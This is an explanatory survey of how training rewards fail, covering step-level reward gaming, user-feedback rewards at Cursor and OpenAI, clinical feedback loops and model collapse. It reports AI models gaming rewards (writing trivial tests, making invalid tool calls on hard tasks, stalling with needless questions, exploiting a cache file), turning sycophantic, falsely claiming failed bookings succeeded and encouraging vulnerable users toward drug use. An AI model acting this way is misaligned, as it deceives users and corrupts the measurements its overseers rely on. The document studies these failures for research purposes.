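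These estimates are noisy because they rest on 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. Final-answer training did little harm to a model that had already learned from worked solutions. Its reasoning errors rose only from 11.4% to 12.1%, which could be chance. The results support the claim that a right answer is poor evidence of sound reasoning more strongly than the claim that final-answer training damages sound reasoning.

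Uesato and colleagues expected a larger gap outside maths, where a wrong step is less likely to make the final result wrong. They recommended outcome supervision when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, partly because a final answer takes a few tokens to write down, compared with hundreds for a worked solution.

### Is a more accurate system simply better?

One objection is that users want right answers and do not care which component found them. The division of labour was only the designers' guess about what would work, so if the decomposer can raise accuracy from 30% to 55% by answering questions itself, perhaps the team should let it.

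Cao and colleagues reply that designers choose roles for reasons that a test of final answers doesn't measure. One reason is that documents change. In the example at the start of this section, memory gave the right answer to 70% of questions and the passages to 60%. If a company then changes its policies so that a fifth of the answers are different, a reader that uses its memory will drop to 56%, while one that follows the passages can stay at 60%. Memory loses its advantage once about one answer in seven has changed. The altered-passage test directly measures how the reader performs when its documents no longer match what it learned.

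Another reason is auditing. A doctor who checks a citation wants to know whether the evidence supports the advice, and an engineer who checks a log wants to find the faulty component. If the reader component does not use the retriever's passages, correcting those passages will not fix the answer, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the retriever was fine.

Drift can also make parts harder to replace. A team might swap in a stronger solver and see little improvement because the decomposer is already solving the problem. Cao and colleagues did not test this, and the evidence on whether components that keep to their roles transfer better is mixed. On the picture task, Subramanian and colleagues found that faithful modules did no better on new combinations of steps. But on a text task, they trained a system on questions about maximums and tested it on questions about minimums, and its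 score rose from 32.3 to 78.3 when they also supervised the modules' outputs.

The objection is therefore strongest when the documents rarely change, nobody needs to inspect the steps, and the team doesn't plan to replace any part. In that case, the sensible response to the decomposer's drift may be to remove the solver and let the larger model answer directly. If the team keeps the solver because it is cheaper to run or easier to audit, the system gained its extra accuracy by giving up that benefit.

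### How step-level rewards fail

Models can also game rewards for individual steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes web agents that earned reward for each useful-looking action and learned to keep filling in form fields without ever submitting the form. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models raised their share of correct steps by splitting simple operations into many tiny ones. When a different formula favoured short solutions, they put everything into a single step. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a model learned to repeat the same criticism, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell.

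A step-level reward can also fail when a later reward influences the same step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained a model to write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them, rewarding it first for valid tests and then for passing them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing also reinforced the earlier test-writing step, so the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. It earned high reward, but its code did badly on separate, good-quality tests.

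Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, trains each step only on its own reward, which can include an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. The model trained this way received less measured reward but wrote better code. MONA cannot prevent gaming within a single step, such as writing code that looks up the expected outputs. The overseer's judgment must also be independent of the actual results. In another experiment, the researchers based that judgment on what happened after the step, and the gaming returned.

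Judging steps in advance can limit performance as well. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who rewarded only sensible-looking moves would probably have trained AlphaGo not to play it. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that in vision and language, systems trained end to end have replaced more structured ones and perform much better.

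Some teams have had success combining the two kinds of reward. In MedAgent-R1, a correct answer earned credit only if the cited evidence supported every claim. This reduced unsupported claims to 4.7%, compared with 12.8% when the model could earn the two rewards separately. Accuracy was 75.1%, slightly higher than with the outcome reward alone. However, the check tests only whether the evidence supports the claims, so the model may not have used that evidence to reach its answer.

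The timing and size of the step-level reward also matter. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave search agents a small extra reward for reasoning from what they had retrieved. When they introduced it after the first epoch, average accuracy across seven datasets rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. When they applied it from the start, the agents followed the evidence more closely but accuracy was only 43.3%, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to gaming and less exploration. *What Broke & Why* points out that if steps earn credit only when the task succeeds, a new model that fails every task gets no reward to learn from. It recommends a loose success requirement at first and a strict one once the model sometimes succeeds.

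## Using the reactions of users as a training signal

In a product with millions of users, usually nobody knows the right answer, so a team can't reward the model for giving it. The most plentiful evidence of quality is how people react. Engineers can turn a click, a thumbs-up, an edit that stays in a file or an annoyed reply into a reward, but these reactions also depend on things other than quality.

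### What a reaction measures

Few users give ratings, and they often do so at particular moments. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that people using Meta's chatbot gave a heart to about 0.1% of its messages, often to end a conversation warmly. A message without a heart was not necessarily bad. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe the same problem with clicks and copies, and add that some responses attract more reactions than others. If users copy 50% of good code responses but only 5% of good explanations, a model trained to increase copying will learn to write code when an explanation would be more useful.

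An edit that stays in a program may contain a bug that nobody has found yet, and a programmer may remove a good edit because their plans changed.

A written reply contains more information, but it needs interpreting. *WildReward* (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages to chatbots. About 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer, and some users complained when the chatbot had rightly refused a sensitive request. Even a fair complaint may not help much. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a strong model answered some questions twice, once from scratch and once with the user's feedback. On one set of real conversations, a scoring model that was given the feedback scored the answer written with feedback higher only 44% of the time.

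Still, users' reactions contain some useful information. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares a model's original response with what it would have written had it known the user's reply. Training on the difference improved results on standard instruction-following tests. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recorded the mouse and eye movements of 59 paid workers as they read responses. With these records, the accuracy of a model that predicts people's preferences rose from 55% to 64%.

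Some teams give users' reactions only a secondary role in training. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a Meta model for social chat. They found users' behaviour noisy even after heavy filtering, so their main reward came from trained annotators. They also predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to help select training examples.

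### A reward for showing nothing

The code editor Cursor has relied on reactions much more directly. (SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).) Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for showing it is

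0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that. The training method needs on-policy data, so the team released a new version and collected its data every 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if the old acceptance rate was 30%, 100 suggestions from the old model would have led to 30 acceptances and 70 rejections. The new model would have made 79 suggestions instead, with about 30 acceptances and 49 rejections.

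### A new version every five hours

Composer is a larger Cursor model that edits files, runs commands and answers questions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described how they retrain it on live use. One cycle takes about five hours.

1. The team serves the current version to users.
2. It collects billions of tokens of their interactions with that version.
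3. It converts users' reactions into rewards.
4. It uses the rewards to update the model's weights.
5. It runs the new version on a set of tests to look for regressions. These include CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the company's own engineers.
6. If the results are good, it deploys the new version and starts again.

The short cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. The rewards are still noisy, partly because each user sees only one attempt at a task. One of the two Composer 2 engineers interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* notes that a simulation can run the same task 16 or 128 times. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the task is fairly easy and the four failures deserve attention. With only one attempt, a success could mean that the model did well or that the task was easy, so live training needs very large batches to average out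 the noise. It also needs a model that is already good, because people will not use a bad one long enough to train it.

Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. After live training, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%. They do not give the number of users or the starting rates. Part of the training reward came from edits, so the increase in edits that stayed may mainly show that training improved something close to what it rewarded. The drop in latency is easier to interpret because it does not depend on users' opinions.

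### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer uses tools by writing commands in a set format, and a command in the wrong format fails. The team originally discarded examples with these invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail.

In a simple version of this kind of training, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, less than the zero from an invalid call. On a task with an 80% chance, a real attempt earns 0.6 on average. Training therefore encourages invalid calls only on hard tasks.

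Discarding records also distorts the team's measurements. Suppose a model completes 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. Given 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, it completes 54 + 8 = 62. If it learns to make an invalid call on every hard task and the team discards those records, the measured success rate rises from 62% to 90%, but the model completes only 54 tasks for users.

The team fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples. In the example above, an invalid call would then earn −1, so attempting the hard task would be the better choice. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they discovered the problem.

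A similar choice arises in simulated training when an attempt exceeds the maximum length. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites other researchers who discarded such attempts and found that outputs grew too quickly, probably because running too long was no longer penalized. Cursor saw no benefit from discarding them in small trials, so it kept them.

In Composer's second failure, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, because a bad edit could lower the reward but a question could not. The team noticed this through monitoring, which included tracking how often Composer made edits. They changed the reward function to stabilise the edit rate, which would otherwise have dropped steeply.

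Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which works as intended because a programmer who has not asked for a suggestion loses little when none appears. Composer's users have asked for work, so a needless question wastes their time. However, penalising every question would discourage Composer from asking when a request is ambiguous.

### The withdrawn update to ChatGPT

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began to withdraw the update because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

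According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several rewards already used in training. It also changed the use of memory and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed only the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

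Training can make a model much more likely to agree with users even when the reward favours agreement only slightly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this effect mathematically, using *N* to represent how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. As a simplified example, suppose 10% of a model's possible answers flatter the user, and the reward always ranks those slightly above the honest ones. If training teaches the model to give the highest-rewarded of *N* sampled answers, the chance of flattery is 1 − 0.9<sup>*N*</sup>, which is 10% for one answer, 34% for four and 81% for sixteen.

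OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour before release. Its offline tests, which run the model on prepared examples, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, though they did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

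By the second day after the full release, monitoring and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a full rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said problems such as unreliability or a bad personality could block a release even when A/B results were good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

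### What controlled experiments found

Han and colleagues tested a similar reward in a controlled experiment. They trained a reward model on a million of the chatbot's messages to predict which would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of a chat model, varying only the weight given to this prediction alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

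| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The model learned to say goodbye more often, and with the highest weight it sometimes did so at every turn. Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase is only about 280 more per million messages. The version with that increase also produced about 21,000 more messages containing "bye" per million.

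Across ten earlier chat models, none trained to earn hearts, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. It could predict hearts well for these models and still be a poor target for training.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to study more serious harm. They took a small model that already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on conversations that these users rated very highly or very poorly. In one task, the model's booking tool failed, but the user could not see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

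In another task, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about a temptation, such as drug use. When only 2% of users gave good ratings for being encouraged to give in, the model learned to recognise those users from clues in the conversation and encourage them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

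Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them. Using the harmful conversations as negative examples, as Cursor did with invalid tool calls, was not clearly better than discarding them. The filtering model may miss subtle manipulation, whereas software can recognise every invalid tool call.

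The researchers designed these simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the results show what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how many real people would give it.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder to get away with. A model that cheats on a simulated task gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and will object. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better. This is true by definition, so the question is whether the reward does capture what users want. Users can expose a trick only if they notice the harm, dislike it and react in a way that the team records.

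Training on real projects avoids two weaknesses of simulated tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a case in which the model, asked to rebuild a deleted feature, recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. According to the Sequoia Capital interview, models can also sometimes detect a simulated environment and try tricks that work only there.

But Cursor found the cache trick with automated monitoring, without any users. Monitoring also caught Composer's unnecessary questions in live training, and Jackson and colleagues do not say that users reported either of the two failures. Programmers probably noticed when an invalid tool call left their task unfinished, but the team discarded those records, so the programmers' annoyance could not lower the reward.

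The ChatGPT update supports the claim better, since feedback after the full release helped reveal the problem within days. However, users' ratings had probably helped cause the problem, and the A/B test had missed it. User feedback was more useful as evidence for people looking for a problem than as a training signal.

Users who notice a problem may also leave. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed the flattery and stopped chatting with the AI, using it only for practical tasks. Suppose 60 of 100 users approve of a chatbot. After an update makes it more flattering, 20 of them stop chatting, and 56 of the remaining 80 approve. The approval rate rises from 60% to 70%, although the number of people who approve falls from 60 to 56. The missing ratings from the 20 who left bias the result in the same way as Cursor's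 discarded tool calls.

The claim is weakest when users like what harms them. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by their company. They simulated conversations from 1,500 real openings and used a separate model to predict whether users would return. Choosing responses only to make users agree achieved 95% of the predicted improvement from their full reward of 26 combined signals. But rewards of this kind also made users write shorter messages and mention less distress, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to users disclosing less rather than feeling better. A team could easily mistake more returning users and fewer mentions of distress for success.

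With the full reward, users expressed more positive feelings and appreciation, and the amount of distress they mentioned did not measurably change. In a live A/B test, more users returned to a model trained with this reward. The team could not measure changes in symptoms on the same scale, so the test does not show whether those users' mental health improved.

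## When the system changes the data it will learn from

A prediction can change the outcome it describes. For example, a medical warning may lead to successful treatment and then look like a false alarm in the records. If a hospital retrains the model on those records, the model's own predictions have helped create its training data. A component's errors can also shift its own inputs, and users' ratings can become its rewards, but in this *feedback loop* predictions change actions in the world, and the outcomes of those actions become training data.

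*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such effects, calls this an outcome feedback loop. Decisions can also change who appears in the data, which the review calls a sampling feedback loop. For example, a lender that rejects most applicants from one town will collect few repayment records there, so its next model will be trained on even less information about the town.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

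Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical hospital that uses a model's survival predictions to decide who receives ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and risky, so the hospital offers it only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model, trained on records from 2015 to 2020, predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Over the next five years, patients like this one do not receive ECMO and die, which makes the low prediction *self-fulfilling*. When the hospital retrains the model on records from those years, the predicted chance falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the records contain no evidence of this for these patients because none of them received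 it.

A *self-defeating* prediction makes its outcome less likely. In Balcarcel and colleagues' other example, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays at a safe level. The model then appears to overestimate risk, especially when treatment works well, and retraining it on these outcomes would weaken a useful warning.

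Accuracy after release is therefore a poor guide to whether a model helps. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital that used to treat everyone starts treating only the patients predicted to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose that when everyone received treatment, six-month survival was 60% for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones. Without treatment, survival in the second group falls to 20%. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, because its use has harmed the patients it predicted would die.

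A model that helps can instead appear to get worse. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated the effect of clinicians treating more of the patients flagged by a published hospital model. As the simulated treatments became more frequent and more effective, the model's measured accuracy fell sharply, although the model had not changed. A hospital that mistook this drop for decay might replace or abandon a working model.

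A model is well *calibrated* when its predicted risks match observed rates. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed outcomes, so it has been useless for treatment decisions.

### What repeated retraining settles on

The effect of retraining again and again depends on how strongly people respond to the predictions. Suppose a group of patients has a 0.6 risk of a complication without treatment. Doctors treat according to the predicted risk *p*, and treatment removes a share *kp* of the risk, up to all of it. The observed risk is then

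0.6 × (1 − *kp*), or 0 if *kp* is 1 or more.

Each time the hospital retrains the model, the new prediction equals the risk observed under the old one. Starting from a correct prediction of the untreated risk, the predictions are:

| Version | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After 1 retraining | 0.42 | 0 |
| After 2 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| After 3 | 0.46 | 0 |
| After 4 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

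With *k* = 0.5, the predictions settle near 0.46, although the untreated risk is still 0.6. With *k* = 2, a prediction of 0.6 leads to enough treatment to prevent every complication. The next model therefore predicts no risk, doctors stop treating, and the complications return.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the general theory. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences its own target. A model with parameters θ produces data with a distribution *D*(θ), and this distribution has *sensitivity* ε if

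distance between *D*(θ) and *D*(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′.

The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest possible loss on the data that its own use produces, so that retraining on this data returns the same model.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if

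ε < γ/β.

Here γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. If two models differ by a distance *d*, their data differ by at most ε*d*, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βε*d*. Because the loss curves by at least γ, the best-fitting models for the two sets of data differ by at most (εβ/γ)*d*. When εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining moves the model closer to the stable one.

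In the hospital example, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.6*k*, so the condition is *k* < 1.67. With *k* = 0.5, each retraining reduces the distance from the stable prediction to 30% of what it was, so three retrainings bring the prediction within 0.004 of it. With *k* = 2, a stable prediction exists at about 0.27, but any small deviation from it grows by 20% with each retraining until the predictions swing between the extremes.

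Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. No stable prediction exists, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

Convergence in a few steps matters because releases can be scarcer than data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. A team can sometimes stop the swings by changing the model more gradually. If the hospital averages each new prediction with the previous one, the predictions settle even with *k* = 2, but they settle at 0.27, less than half the untreated risk. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) finds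 a similar role for regularisation, a penalty that restrains a model's parameters. Engineers normally use it to help a model perform well on new cases, but here it limits the model's influence on its own data.

### Why a stable model may be a poor one

The stable prediction of 0.46 matches the observed risk exactly, so an ordinary check would show no error. The original model predicted 0.6 and led doctors to remove 30% of the risk, leaving 42 complications per 100 patients. The stable model leads them to remove 23%, leaving 46. Retraining improved the model's calibration but caused about four more complications per 100 patients.

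Stability means only that the data a model produces give no reason to change it. The ECMO model is stable at 0% because no patient receives the treatment that could prove it wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

A stable model may not have the lowest prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because it makes the chance of heads exactly 75%. But a forecast of 83.3% has a lower average squared error, 0.183 rather than 0.188, although the chance of heads is then only 76.7%. The higher forecast makes heads more likely, and a more biased coin is easier to predict.

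Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which fits the current data better, from *steering*, which changes the data to make them easier to predict. In medicine, steering could be disastrous, because a model would score perfectly if every patient it predicted would die did die, whatever the cause.

When a model's influence is weak, the stable model and the one with the lowest error are close together. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between them is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. When the influence is stronger, the two models can be far apart. In an example cited in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), retraining converges to a model that maximises the error on the data it produces when the sensitivity is between half of the convergence limit and the full limit. Even a small gap in prediction error doesn't show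 how patients fare, because the loss does not include their health.

### Simulated hospitals and a national risk score

Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated the use of two models with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. One model predicted death and the other acute kidney injury, both within five days of admission. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports the results of three scenarios:

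- A hospital used the death model and retrained it once. The model lost 9 to 39% of its specificity, which is the share of patients without the outcome that it correctly leaves unflagged.
- A hospital used the kidney model and then trained a new death model. The new model lost 8 to 15% of its specificity.
- A hospital used both models together. Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28%.

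HealthDay adds that the first comparison held sensitivity, the share of deaths that the model catches, at 90%. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients survive. A model with 80% specificity would flag 180 of those survivors unnecessarily. If it lost a quarter of that specificity, its specificity would fall to 60% and its false alarms would double to 360.

The second scenario shows that one model can affect another's training data even if the two never exchange data. According to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, a model that helps doctors prevent one condition can also prevent deaths it would have caused. The death records then change, and a team using them to train a new model to predict deaths may not know why they changed.

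The study shows that retraining can do serious damage under plausible conditions. It was a simulation and did not measure damage in a working hospital, so the size of the losses depends on how it modeled clinicians' responses and the effects of treatment.

Scotland has faced the same problem with a real system, SPARRA, which estimates a person's risk of needing emergency hospital admission within a year. Version 3 has been in use since 2012–13, and family doctors can look up their patients' scores. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) trained version 4 on records of about 4.8 million residents from 2013 to 2018, when version 3 was already in use. In testing, version 4 was better than version 3 at ranking people by risk. The 50,000 people it ranked highest included about 4,000 more who were later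 admitted or died than version 3's top 50,000 did.

But doctors could see version 3's scores throughout the period that supplied both the training and the test data. Suppose version 3 gives a group of patients a correct risk score of 40%, and their doctors respond with extra care that reduces the risk to 25%. Version 4 will learn 25%, and the test data will match that figure. If version 4 then replaces version 3, doctors will see a lower score and may withdraw the care that had lowered the risk. Liley and colleagues could not measure the size of this effect, because Scotland has no comparable population whose doctors lack access to the scores.

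One proposal is to show doctors the higher of the two scores. In the example, the score would stay at 40%. This protects against underestimating risk, but slightly worsens ranking and calibration. It also keeps a score high when the risk has fallen for other reasons, such as a better drug, and it makes the new system depend on a model whose parameters date from 2012.

### Models retrained on their own output

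Generative models can create a more direct loop, because their outputs can become training examples for the next version. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) uses the term *model collapse* for the decline that can occur as generated data accumulate over successive versions.

Rare cases are often the first to disappear. Suppose 1% of real examples are of a rare kind, and each new model trains on 100 examples generated by the previous one. Even if each example the first model generates has exactly a 1% chance of being the rare kind, the chance that none of the 100 are is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model trained on examples without the rare kind may never generate it.

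Errors in common cases can also build up, depending on what happens to the original data. For example, a model that learns only an average might estimate it from 1,000 real measurements, with a typical error of one unit, and then generate 1,000 artificial measurements with the same spread around that estimate.

If each new version trains only on the latest artificial measurements, it keeps the previous version's error and adds a new one. Random errors partly cancel, so the typical error grows with the square root of the number of versions and reaches 10 units after 100. If each version instead trains on the original measurements and all the artificial ones so far, each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data. The typical error after 100 versions is only 1.3 units, and it never grows much beyond that.

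*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable when generated data fully replace normally distributed real data, but argues that keeping even 1% real data changes that result. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) says that small fixed shares of real data are not enough, and finds that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. Both points hold in the simple example. If 1% of each version's 1,000 measurements are new and real, the error stops growing, but only once it reaches about 7 units. With 10%, it stops at about 2.3.

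The answer also depends on what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. This standard is stricter than asking whether errors keep growing, because a model can fail it without getting steadily worse. For example, *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

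Keeping the original data prevents performance from declining but does not improve it. In the simple example, the error never falls below its original one unit because the artificial measurements contain no new information about the world. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) likewise shows that accumulating data cannot improve performance from one round to the next. To improve it, someone has to add information, for example by checking or correcting the outputs.

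*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes one way to train a model on questions the system generates. In each round, the system generates many candidate questions and selects a limited number that target the current model's weaknesses. A strong, verified labeller answers them. The team adds the new questions and answers to all the earlier verified data and retrains from the same base model rather than the previous version, so one version's errors do not pass directly into the next version's weights.

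*SynthSentry* (2026) points out that remedies like these assume that a team controls the loop, knows which model generated the data, or has labels. A team that retrains a component on its own logs can usually meet at least one of these conditions if it marks which text the component wrote, but a company that collects text from the web often can't meet any of them.

Numerical predictions can contaminate data in the same way. If sellers set house prices by a model's estimates, sale prices will move towards those estimates and the model's errors will shrink, even if the estimates were poor guides to what buyers would otherwise have paid. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) derives conditions under which errors in such a loop shrink towards zero or spread without limit. Its experiments on two artificial datasets matched the theory.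 Errors that fall after release may therefore be a sign that the model is learning from its own predictions.

### Keeping some cases free of the model's influence

The most direct remedy is to choose some cases at random and handle them without the model. If the hospital in the earlier example does this for 500 of its 10,000 patients, their records will show a risk of about 0.6, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, however strongly doctors respond to predictions for the other patients. Retraining the model on these records avoids the feedback loop.

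Withholding the original model can harm the patients in that group. If it would have reduced their risk from 0.6 to 0.42, about 90 more of the 500 will have complications without it. Withholding a model is easiest to justify when it is new and nobody knows whether it helps. Once a hospital has good evidence that it does, continuing to withhold it may be unethical. A comparison group therefore needs to exist from the first release, and Scotland's nationwide use of SPARRA shows how hard it is to create one later. The harm is much smaller in some other systems, such as a fraud filter that lets through a small random sample of low-value payments.

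Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomised trials mainly to find out whether a model improves patients' outcomes, but the comparison group can also supply training data. They suggest randomly assigning whole hospitals, units or teams, known as *clusters*. A doctor who saw predictions for only half of their patients could apply lessons from those patients to the others.

Such trials are expensive, and *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* notes that they typically take at least a year, by which time the model may be out of date. Medical definitions can also change. In 2016, international guidelines adopted a new definition of sepsis, and models trained on the old one performed erratically against it. A small permanent comparison group avoids the need for a new trial of every version, but the ethical question remains for as long as the group exists.

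### Recording what people did

A simpler step is to log each prediction, the model version that made it, whether anyone saw it, and what they did next. Vaid and colleagues called for hospitals to track the patients whose care a model has influenced, and ACP Internist notes that most proposed remedies depend on this information.

The log helps a team interpret a fall in accuracy. Suppose a model predicts kidney injury in 100 patients and only 40 develop it. If clinicians gave preventive treatment to 90 of the 100, the treatment may have prevented many injuries. If they ignored nearly all the warnings, the model probably overestimates the risk.

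Even a complete log does not show what would have happened to treated patients without treatment. Leaving them out and retraining on the rest can bias the model, because untreated patients are usually different. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are severely ill, with a 0.8 risk of complications if untreated, and half are mildly ill, with a risk of 0.4. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, which leaves 100 severe and 400 mild cases untreated. Complications occur in 80 + 160 = 240 of these 500, so a model that did not account for severity would learn an untreated risk of 0.48, although the average across all 1,000 patients is 0.6.

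Adding treatment to the model's inputs does not by itself solve the problem. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) examined a New Zealand model of cardiovascular disease. For one example patient, it predicts a five-year risk of 11% if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she does not. The medication is very unlikely to cause the higher risk. People who take it have often had high blood pressure in the past, which the model does not include.

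### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that models for treatment decisions predict a patient's risk under a specified treatment choice, such as not starting the treatment. Ordinary models predict the risk under the care that similar patients received in the past. One such model predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma because hospitals had treated them intensively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it might have discharged the patients who most needed care.

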